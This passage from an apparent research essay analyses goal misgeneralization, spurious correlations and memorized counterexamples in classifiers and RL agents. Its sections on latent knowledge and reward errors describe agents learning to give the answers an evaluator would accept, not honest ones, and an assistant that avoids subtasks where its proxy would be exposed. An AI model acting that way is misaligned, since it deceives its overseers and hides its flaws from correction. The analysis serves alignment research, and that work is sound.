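For images, this means replacing a boat with a truck, keeping the blue background, and checking whether the model still leans toward "boat". If the background doesn't affect the model's output, $\mathcal C$ is zero.

For ordinary linear regression with more examples than input dimensions, $\mathcal C$ is zero on average, however strongly *x* and *y* are correlated. The fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error that comes only from label noise, which is unrelated to the background. The model begins to rely on the background once we add a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss.

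A two-feature version shows why. Let *x* and *y* each be +1 or −1 and agree 90% of the time, as in the majority of 90% in the earlier examples, so that their correlation is 0.8. Let the label equal *x*. With unlimited data and a penalty τ, the best weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{core}}=\frac{1+\tau-0.64}{(1+\tau)^2-0.64},\qquad w_{\mathrm{spu}}=\frac{0.8\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-0.64}$$

With no penalty, the weight on the feature that determines the label is 1 and the weight on the spurious feature is 0. At τ = 0.6, they are 0.5 and 0.25. Because the penalty applies to squared weights, it is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features than when it is all on one. In this example, $\mathcal C$ is 0.8 times the spurious weight. It rises from zero to 0.2 at τ = 0.6, then falls to about 0.05 at τ = 10.

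Reliance on the spurious feature falls at high penalties because all of the model's output shrinks, but the spurious weight grows relative to the core weight, from half of it at τ = 0.6 to more than three quarters at τ = 10. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the general problem has the same rise and fall, with an effective penalty somewhat larger than λ. They also prove that, when examples far outnumber dimensions and the data meet some other conditions, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning the penalty for ordinary accuracy therefore leaves some reliance on the spurious feature, which helps on data where the correlation holds.

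This is consistent with the finding that strong regularization lowers the worst-group error of large reweighted classifiers. Regularization helps those classifiers by preserving the effect of the extra weight on the minority. The ordinary loss gives the minority no extra weight, and Sagawa and colleagues found that strong regularization under that loss left worst-group error unchanged or raised it.

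To study overparameterization, Bombari and Mondelli pass the input through *p* random nonlinear features and fit only the last layer. They prove that if *p* grows faster than the number of examples *n*, this model makes almost the same predictions as plain linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

where $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function (the nonlinearity applied to each feature) and $\tilde\mu$ measures the rest. Even with λ set to zero the first term remains, so the large model behaves as if it had a penalty, and it relies on the spurious feature.

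That first term does not contain *p*, so once the model is far larger than the dataset, adding parameters changes nothing. This fits the flat curves that Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch. The choice of activation function can matter more than size. With 2,000 examples and *d* = 400, a common activation (tanh) gives an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear one gives about 0.005 and almost no reliance. The analysis does not cover reweighting or models of intermediate size.

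### What pretraining changes

In all these accounts, a model's choice of feature depends on how easily it can use each one. Pretraining changes how easy each feature is to use before the model sees any training example for the task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), whose findings *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) summarizes, gave networks two features that predicted the label equally well. The networks usually came to represent whichever feature a linear classifier could read out more easily before training. Some networks relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive one that was not. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that they could predict which feature a language model would use from how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. *Reinforcement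 Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on that result.

A network can represent the core feature and still not use it. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet on Waterbirds with the ordinary loss, and its worst-group accuracy was 68.8%. They then retrained only the last layer, which combines the features into a decision, on held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1%. A network trained with group DRO scored 90.6% before this step and 90% after it. Ordinary training had therefore produced features of the bird about as good as those from group DRO, and the problem was mostly how the last layer weighted them. Across their image tasks, the choice of architecture and pretraining strongly affected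 feature quality, while strong regularization usually had little effect.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, found the same gap in language models and measured how much pretraining closes it. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also used the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fit two different rules. In one task, for example, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then tested the model on new sentences with only one of the two properties to see which rule it had learned.

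In separate tests with unambiguous data, most of the models learned the grammatical rule, including most of those with little pretraining. When the data were ambiguous, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public version favored the grammatical rule with any consistency, though it still often followed the surface rule.

Warstadt and colleagues next replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted the grammatical rule and contradicted the surface rule. These sentences are counterexamples, like waterbirds on land. The model pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule at between 0.1% and 0.3% counterexamples, and those pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%. The model pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In one pairing of rules, the public version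 needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not pass by memorizing the counterexamples. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, because Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for smaller amounts of text.

With enough pretraining, a handful of exceptions changed the rule the model learned, whereas the memorization hypothesis predicts that the model would just store them. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested whether exceptions also change the learned rule in ordinary datasets, where nobody planted the counterexamples.

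Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on MultiNLI, where a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. A test set called HANS contains pairs that break this pattern. For instance, "The lawyer who called the judge left" does not entail "the judge left". They also fine-tuned models to recognize paraphrases, using pairs of questions from Quora. Questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing in that data, but not in a test set called PAWS.

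| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random start | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, pretraining helped a great deal and model size helped too, although the base model pretrained on ten times as much text beat the large model. On PAWS, neither made much difference.

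Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to a few counterexamples in the training data. Of the 393,000 pairs in MultiNLI, 727 resemble those in HANS. To test whether such pairs mattered, they removed the pairs without entailment whose two sentences shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Pretraining had let the models generalize from a few counterexamples, but had not itself taught them to distrust shared words.

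Only 247 of the 364,000 pairs in the Quora data are like those in PAWS. This probably only partly explains the poor results, because the pattern is also harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and grammatically more complex.

Tu and colleagues also found that longer training helped. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. LaBonte and colleagues found that long training lowered accuracy on counterexamples in CelebA and CivilComments, but only when they sampled the smaller class more often or gave it extra weight. Tu and colleagues gave counterexamples no extra weight. The tasks also differ, so the weighting may not explain the whole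 difference in results.

### Tests on newer models

The models in these two studies from 2020 are tiny by current standards; the larger BERT has 340 million parameters. Later work has confirmed that more pretraining often helps, but gives less support to the idea that size alone does. In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more pretraining data and more parameters generally relied less on biased features, though there were exceptions, including one of the larger models. Of the models that were not fine-tuned on the task, one had almost as little bias as people, while another had more than the fine-tuned models.

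*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, covering 194 public vision-language models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. These models learn from captioned pictures and can label a new picture by choosing the description that fits it best. The tests included CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an added object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can mislead it. ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, served as the measure of ordinary accuracy. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means no relation.

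| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but the results varied widely. The larger model had higher worst-group accuracy in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, and in one family worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4%, then rose to 50.4% as size increased. Size alone seems to have no dependable effect on worst-group accuracy here.

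A possible reason, judging from the UrbanCars pictures, is that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car. Accuracy rose with model size when both the background and the object matched the car (a correlation of 0.52), but the correlation was only 0.16 when neither did.

Sarridis and colleagues did not train the models on either task, so their study measures reliance on misleading features and cannot show whether a model memorizes exceptions. Results for fine-tuned language models are also mixed. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up accidental correlations from the same fine-tuning data, and that the smallest did so most consistently.

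### What matters more than parameter count

The spurious feature is one of the more important variables. In experiments on several image datasets, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found worse results for rare groups when the feature's correlation with the label was stronger. Models relied almost entirely on the feature when it was very simple, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark. Bombari and Mondelli found a similar pattern when they scrambled the regularities in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to different degrees. The harder a background was to learn, the less the model relied on it.

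Pretraining data also matter more than model size in the study by Sarridis and colleagues, though it is less clear which property of the data is responsible. They credit curation, the filtering of captioned pictures for quality, with raising the average on UrbanCars from 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection to 78.7% for models trained on a filtered one of similar size. But these averages come from different sets of models. In the same results, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of another collection both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered version did far better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). The link with the amount of data is more consistent, and it held when they changed the wording of the descriptions.

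Counterexamples have to be varied as well as numerous if a model is to learn more than the exceptions it has seen. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two vision-language models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, on pictures with many kinds of misleading cue and testing them on kinds that the training set did not contain. As the share of such pictures in the training set rose from none to all, accuracy on the unseen kinds improved, so the models had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell at the same time. The researchers suspect another shortcut. A model trained mostly on misleading scenes may learn to avoid the answer the scene suggests, even when the scene is informative.

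## What rare counterexamples become when the thing learned is a goal

Before asking whether the classifier account applies to the mouse in the maze, we need a counterpart for each of its parts.

| Classifier | Goal learning | The mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Behavior that does best by the intended goal | A shortest route to the cheese |
| Majority example | Training situation in which pursuing the proxy also does best by the intended goal | A training maze with the cheese in the corner |
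| Minority example | Training situation in which pursuing the proxy can do badly by the intended goal | A training maze with the cheese elsewhere |
| Memorized example | Good behavior that works in one training situation only | A stored route to the cheese in one maze |
| New minority example | New situation in which pursuing the proxy can do badly | A new maze with the cheese elsewhere |

The comparison is inexact because a maze can have several best routes, while a picture has one correct label. Training also gives the classifier the correct label for every picture, including those it gets wrong, but gives the mouse only the reward for the route it took.

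### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the majority and minority rows formally. They call a situation a level, written θ. For the mouse, a level is one maze layout. *R* is the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the return that a policy π can expect in level θ under *R*, meaning the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

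$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short on the intended goal:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$$

These definitions treat the two goals differently. Suppose a maze has one piece of cheese in the corner and another equally close to the mouse, and only the first piece the mouse reaches earns a reward. The mouse can earn the most reward possible without visiting the corner. But the level is still non-distinguishing, because every best route to the corner is also a best route to cheese, so training in this maze can't penalize the proxy.

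A distinguishing level doesn't penalize every policy that pursues the proxy. If the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner may reach the cheese by accident.

The share of *C*-distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, with β larger than α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that all other levels are non-distinguishing, which leaves out levels where pursuing the proxy loses some reward but no more than *C*. They focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β close to 1.

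### How a proxy can survive training

If α is zero, pursuing the proxy does as well as pursuing the intended goal in every training level, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin. Better optimization cannot help, because the proxy causes no loss that training could reduce.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result. It calls a training environment ambiguous if two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies under all the conditions available for training. If the objectives diverge substantially under other conditions, a training method that doesn't favor one optimal agent over another may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective there. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. As long as the engineer is always right, predicting the truth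 and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward. The two predictions differ when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

If α is small but not zero, a policy that pursues the proxy loses some reward in training, though perhaps too little to matter. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues model it as finding any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a tolerance ε of the best. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than β*C* short on the intended goal.

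The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, it does whatever is best for the proxy, which is also best for the intended goal. In each distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy's best policies that falls more than *C* short. If π* is a policy that is best for the intended goal in every level, then

$$V^R(\pi^*;\text{train})-V^R(\pi;\text{train})\ \le\ \alpha\cdot 1\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

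$$V^R(\pi^*;\text{deploy})-V^R(\pi;\text{deploy})\ >\ \beta C$$

The first line holds because the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others. The second holds because the policy loses more than *C* in a share β of the deployment levels. If α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.45 in deployment.

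The bound β*C* also puts a number on how low the reward must be for an agent to count as misgeneralizing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behavior but not this threshold.

Better optimization helps when the proxy persists only because its losses in training are small. The policy in the proof loses more than α*C* = 0.005 in training, so a tolerance of 0.005 or less rules it out. A policy that pursues the proxy in only a few of the distinguishing levels could still stay within that tolerance, but it would usually do less harm in deployment too.

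Memorization would take away this remedy. Suppose training reuses a fixed set of levels, and a policy pursues the intended goal perfectly in those levels and the proxy everywhere else. Its training loss is zero, so no tolerance, however small, rules it out. In deployment, it falls more than *C* short in every distinguishing level outside the training set. If there are vastly more possible mazes than training mazes, that is nearly every distinguishing level, and with the same β and *C* its deployment loss is again about 0.45 or more.

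This is the memorization hypothesis in the notation of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. It extends their analysis and is not a published theorem. Such a policy exists, because their definition allows a policy to observe the level and respond to each one differently, and a large enough lookup table could do that. The hypothesis still lacks a proof that training would produce this policy rather than one that goes to the cheese in every level. Sagawa and colleagues proved a result of that kind for linear classifiers, under strong conditions.

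Reducing ε would still help if the tolerance applied to every level that could occur in training, because no policy can do well on nearly all of them by memorizing a few. But training can only measure performance on the levels it uses, so it matters whether they repeat. With the standard training method, Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new mazes for each round of training, so memorizing a route through one maze would have been almost useless. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level, so those agents had more opportunity to memorize levels.

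### What would give the intended goal exceptions

In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature was noisy, so a classifier that relied on it also had to memorize some points. A model could learn a proxy instead of the intended goal in the same way only if pursuing the intended goal sometimes failed to earn the reward, which could happen if the reward contained an error.

Suppose training covers 10,000 situations, and the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior in 400 of them. The reward correctly favors the intended goal in 100 of these and wrongly favors the proxy in the other 300.

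| Goal that earns the reward | Situations | Exceptions to the intended goal | Exceptions to the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the intended goal | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the proxy | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A system that earns the reward in every situation must memorize 300 exceptions if it otherwise pursues the intended goal, but only 100 if it otherwise pursues the proxy. A bias toward fewer exceptions would therefore favor the proxy. If the reward were right everywhere, the intended goal would have no exceptions and the proxy would have 400.

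Where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. Here the reward is wrong in 3% of all situations, but in 75% of those where the goals differ. If the same 300 errors were spread evenly, only 12 would fall where the goals differ, and the other 288 would contradict both goals. The intended goal would then have 300 exceptions, and the proxy would have 676. The proxy has fewer exceptions only if the reward is wrong in more than half of the situations where the goals differ.

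An engineer who labels code makes mistakes on subtle bugs, so the labeling errors can be concentrated in the cases where code looks correct to the engineer but isn't.

But if the errors are that concentrated, the failure is no longer goal misgeneralization. In the example, the proxy earns the reward in 9,900 situations and the intended goal in only 9,700. By the test that Langosco and colleagues propose, this is reward misspecification, because the unwanted behavior scores well on the training reward. The same is true whenever all situations count equally, since the goal with fewer exceptions then also earns more reward. So reward errors can make a bias toward few exceptions favor a proxy, but only if the reward already favors that proxy.

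If the errors follow a pattern, training may also favor learning that pattern over learning the proxy. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every optimal agent gives the answers the evaluator would judge correct, not the honest ones. In the example, a system that learned the pattern behind the 300 errors would have no exceptions to memorize, so a bias toward few exceptions would favor it over a system that learned either goal. The theorem applies to agents that are optimal over whole distributions of situations, not to an agent that has memorized particular mistakes.

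Poor perception is a closer match for a noisy core feature, because it can make the evidence about the intended goal unreliable even when the reward is correct. Suppose the reward is always correct, the cheese is in the corner in 9,900 of 10,000 mazes, and the mouse mistakes something else for the cheese in 3% of the mazes. Going to what looks like cheese then fails in about 300 mazes, while going to the corner fails in 100, so the proxy again has fewer exceptions.

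This depends on the mouse being misled. If it can't see the cheese in 3% of the mazes, it can go to the cheese when the cheese is visible and to the corner otherwise. That rule fails in only about three mazes, where the cheese is both out of sight and outside the corner. A mouse that follows this rule has mostly learned the intended goal.

If the reward is reliable and the mouse can see the cheese, reaching the cheese always earns the reward. The mouse could then learn a proxy goal instead only if the proxy is faster to learn, as the larger spurious feature was in the classifier experiments. Early in training, two goals that agree in 99% of mazes are reinforced almost equally, so the mouse may first learn to find the corner if that is easier.

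Some evidence suggests that proxies can be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy reward than when they trained on the true reward itself. But we have no theory for predicting which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young, who trained agents on either one goal or two goals in succession, write that we still lack a predictive understanding of how such behavior arises.

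### Stored routes and the agent's own data

A mouse that stores a route as a list of moves has to get every move right, because one slip may put it on a square where it has no stored move. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, it would complete a 30-move route without a slip only about 74% of the time. Agents usually make some random moves in training to explore, so a stored list would be fragile unless it also covered the surrounding squares.

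The mouse could instead store a destination for each odd maze and use its general navigation skill to get there. This would take far less capacity and would still work after a wrong move. It would also fit the hypothesis better, since it combines navigation that generalizes with destinations that don't. But a network that can already detect cheese could more simply make the cheese its destination in every maze. Memorizing destinations would help mainly if individual mazes were easier for the network to recognize than cheese.

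Exceptions might also interfere with the general rule. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, memorizing one point hardly affects predictions on the others. But mazes share many features, so a response memorized for one might affect behavior in another.

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies such interference in a different task. The model must infer from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C" that A ranks above C, while memorizing some pairs that break the order. In kernel models, which make predictions from similarities between inputs, exceptions made it much harder to generalize the order. Success depended on how the model represented the items. Experiments with fine-tuned language models supported the theory. If goals behave this way, many exceptions could disrupt the proxy itself instead of being memorized alongside it.

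Reinforcement learning also differs from classification because the agent's behavior affects its training data. Langosco and colleagues note that every policy update shifts the training distribution. A mouse that has learned to run straight to the corner may never reach cheese that lies elsewhere. Unless exploration takes it there, it has no successful route to memorize and will keep failing in the odd training mazes. Testing it separately on those mazes would reveal the failure. Systems that learn by imitating correct examples are closer to classifiers, since each example shows them the right behavior.

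In a long task, the agent can also influence which situations it meets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define α over levels drawn from a fixed distribution, so the mouse can't change α. An assistant that chose its own subtasks might avoid those where its proxy does badly. It would then have few exceptions to memorize, even if such situations were common in the world.

### Whether a proxy with exceptions is still a goal

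If a mouse goes to the corner in most mazes but to the cheese in a hundred others, calling the corner its goal may seem arbitrary. Perhaps the mouse only has a large collection of stored responses. Langosco and colleagues use a comparison between agents and devices that can make this objection precise. The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which calculates how well each kind of explanation predicts a sequence of moves.

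Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent with a given goal usually takes a best action but errs at some unknown rate, and they average over all possible rates. Suppose exactly one of four moves is best at each step, and the system makes *k* other moves in *T* steps. The probability of its trajectory is then

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k}$$

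For 100 steps, the negative logarithm of this probability is 4.6 with no errors, 46 with ten and 74 with twenty. A higher number means the goal explains the behavior less well, so every move that does not serve the goal weakens the case for attributing that goal to the system.

Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid. It classified a policy as an agent when the policy walked to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The agent explanation scored 14.1 and the device explanation 30, where lower is better. Another policy followed a single route if it happened to cross it and otherwise moved at random. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which gives it about a 7% probability of being an agent. The researchers generated these trajectories from simple rules, not from trained networks, so the test shows that the method can separate clear cases.

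For a mouse with memorized exceptions, the goal we infer depends on which mazes we observe. Their definition of goal misgeneralization uses only trajectories from the new environment, where the mouse always heads for the corner, so the method would classify it as an agent that pursues the corner. In the training mazes, the mouse always takes a best route to the cheese, so the same method would infer that its goal is the cheese. The stored responses look like exceptions only when we consider both sets of mazes.

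We can compare the two explanations by length, since Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions more prior weight. Suppose the training set contains 100 mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and we then watch the mouse go to the corner in *m* new mazes of that kind. The description "it goes to the corner" needs a list of 100 exceptions, and "it goes to the cheese" needs a list of *m*. All the evidence for the proxy comes from the new mazes, and the corner gives the shorter description once *m* is greater than 100.

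The same reasoning limits how many exceptions a goal can have. Specifying which 100 of 10,000 mazes are exceptions takes about 800 bits. If half were exceptions, the list would take about 10,000 bits. Recording whether the mouse goes to the corner in each maze would take just as many, so calling the corner its goal would explain nothing.

Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one example, Orseau and colleagues moved an object on a grid toward one balloon and then toward another. A device explained the movement better than an agent with a single fixed goal, scoring 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). But an agent that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.3, better than either. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for switching. An observer who did could describe the mouse as an agent with two goals,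 one for most mazes and another for a few.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains why this ambiguity is hard to avoid. The method uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, roughly the view that we can only ask how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires fits a system's behavior, because there is no observer-independent fact about whether the system has goals.

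The objection therefore limits when we should describe the result as a proxy goal, but it does not refute the memorization hypothesis. Whether the mouse reaches the cheese in new mazes does not depend on how we describe it. If it misses the cheese but finds its way to the corner from unfamiliar starting points, describing the corner as its proxy goal is useful because it predicts where the mouse will go next. If it wanders or gets stuck, it has lost the ability to navigate, and we have no reason to credit it with a goal.

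## What experiments with reinforcement learning agents show

Several studies have trained agents in games where pursuing a proxy always or almost always achieved the intended goal during training. They mostly report what the agents do in new levels. To judge whether memorization contributed to that behavior, we also need to know whether the agents succeeded in the rare training levels where the proxy and the goal differed, and whether they practiced those levels often enough to memorize them.

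### A coin at the end of every level

The agent that ran past the coin was playing CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable place, the agent still got past the obstacles on its way to the end.

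An agent that cannot see the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen. The trained agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would. The coin therefore had some influence on them, though usually not enough to change where they went.

The network has two parts. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward remains, which the training method uses to improve the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the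 wall. A single network can hold more than one proxy, and its behavior may not match the proxy that its value estimates suggest.

The coin was never anywhere else in these runs, so the agents had no exceptions to memorize. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. When they did this in only 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin in new levels far less often, and larger shares helped more.

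The agents improved in levels they had never seen, so they must have learned something about coins in general. In this game, then, a few thousand exceptions were enough to change what the agents pursued. They could in principle have kept moving right in general and memorized the exceptions instead. With the usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, and an agent practiced for an average of 2,000 steps in each.

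### A location proxy that survives its counterexamples

A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

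The mouse seems more likely to have learned to go to the corner area and then to any cheese nearby than to have learned to go to the exact corner and memorized the exceptions, although the experiment was not designed to tell the two apart. If the region is two squares by two, for instance, the cheese is outside the exact corner in three quarters of the training mazes. These mazes are counterexamples to the narrower proxy, so a mouse with that proxy would need to memorize a response for most of the training set. The broader proxy has no exceptions in training, so the mouse would have nothing to memorize.

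The share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal therefore depends on which proxy we consider. If a designer adds counterexamples to the proxy "go to the corner", the agent may only learn to search near the corner.

In a third game, keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key per chest. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

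The idea of memorized exceptions fits this game badly because there is no small, clearly separate group of training levels in which the proxy goes wrong. Collecting keys is useful in training because the agent needs them to open chests, and collecting too many wastes a little time in many mazes instead of causing complete failure in a few.

### Rare levels that never come back

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of these games on a 13-by-13 grid and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%. They also ran baselines at 0% and 100%. The standard training method, domain randomization, draws new levels for each round.

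| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed for standard training to avoid misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |

In the third game, the cheese is on a dish in most training mazes and away from the dish in the others. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no reward.

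Below these thresholds, the agents could still navigate competently. They earned high rewards in ordinary levels, and they did well in distinguishing levels when scored by the proxy.

This looks similar to the failure of classifiers on waterbirds on land. The main difference is that the mazes practically never repeated, since each square of the grid had a 25% chance of being a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games, with 256 mazes running in parallel for 128 steps per round. They would have seen about 1.6 million mazes if each parallel run got one new maze per round. The network made several passes over the data from each round, then trained on new mazes, where a memorized route was no use.

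The test setup gives a stronger reason to rule out memorization. The test mazes came from the same generator as the rare training mazes, so an agent that failed in the test mazes at the end of training would also have failed in most of the rare mazes it was then training on. These agents had therefore not fitted their exceptions, unlike the large classifiers, which labeled every minority picture in the training set correctly.

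A weak incentive explains the failure better. When 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, an agent that fails in all of them loses so little reward that the loss can fall within the optimizer's tolerance ε. At 10%, the loss can be ten times as large, and training mostly corrected the failure.

If this explanation is right, longer training should help, because it gives the optimizer more time to remove small losses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish game by extending standard training to 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, the extra training helped less and less, and even the longest runs did not eliminate misgeneralization.

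The number of distinguishing levels may matter as well as their share. By the same count as before, an agent trained with a share of 0.1% sees about 1,600 of them in 200 million steps and almost 12,000 in 1.5 billion. With a share of 1%, an agent sees about 16,000 in the standard 200 million steps, which was enough to prevent misgeneralization in this game. These figures would be consistent with the agent needing roughly ten thousand different distinguishing levels, whatever their share. But the longer runs covered only one game with three random seeds, and in the corner game 16,000 distinguishing levels at a share of 1% were not enough.

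### How strongly the proxy shows

The threshold depends on how easy the proxy is to learn, as well as on incentive. In the dish game, the agent's input includes grids, called layers, that mark where each kind of object is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the cheese one layer and the dish six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave the dish only one layer, standard training was somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding layers made misgeneralization considerably more likely, although the reward and the share of distinguishing levels stayed the same.

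This resembles the classifier experiments in which a spurious feature was larger than the core feature. If a linear model read these layers, and the cheese was on the dish in nearly every maze, the first step of training would increase the weight on each of the seven layers by about the same amount. Six of the layers show the dish, so the dish's contribution to the output would grow six times as fast as the cheese's. The agents' networks are not linear, so this only suggests why the extra layers had such an effect.

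An agent can also learn the intended goal in part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout from the corner game, kept the mouse's starting square fixed, and put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels found the cheese on more of the squares, but some still failed to collect it from certain squares. A learned response can thus work in many unfamiliar cases but not all, even when the agent had no opportunity to memorize levels.

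In a further test, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only in a square region around the corner. Agents trained in the standard way then did badly in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of that region.

### When agents train on the same levels again and again

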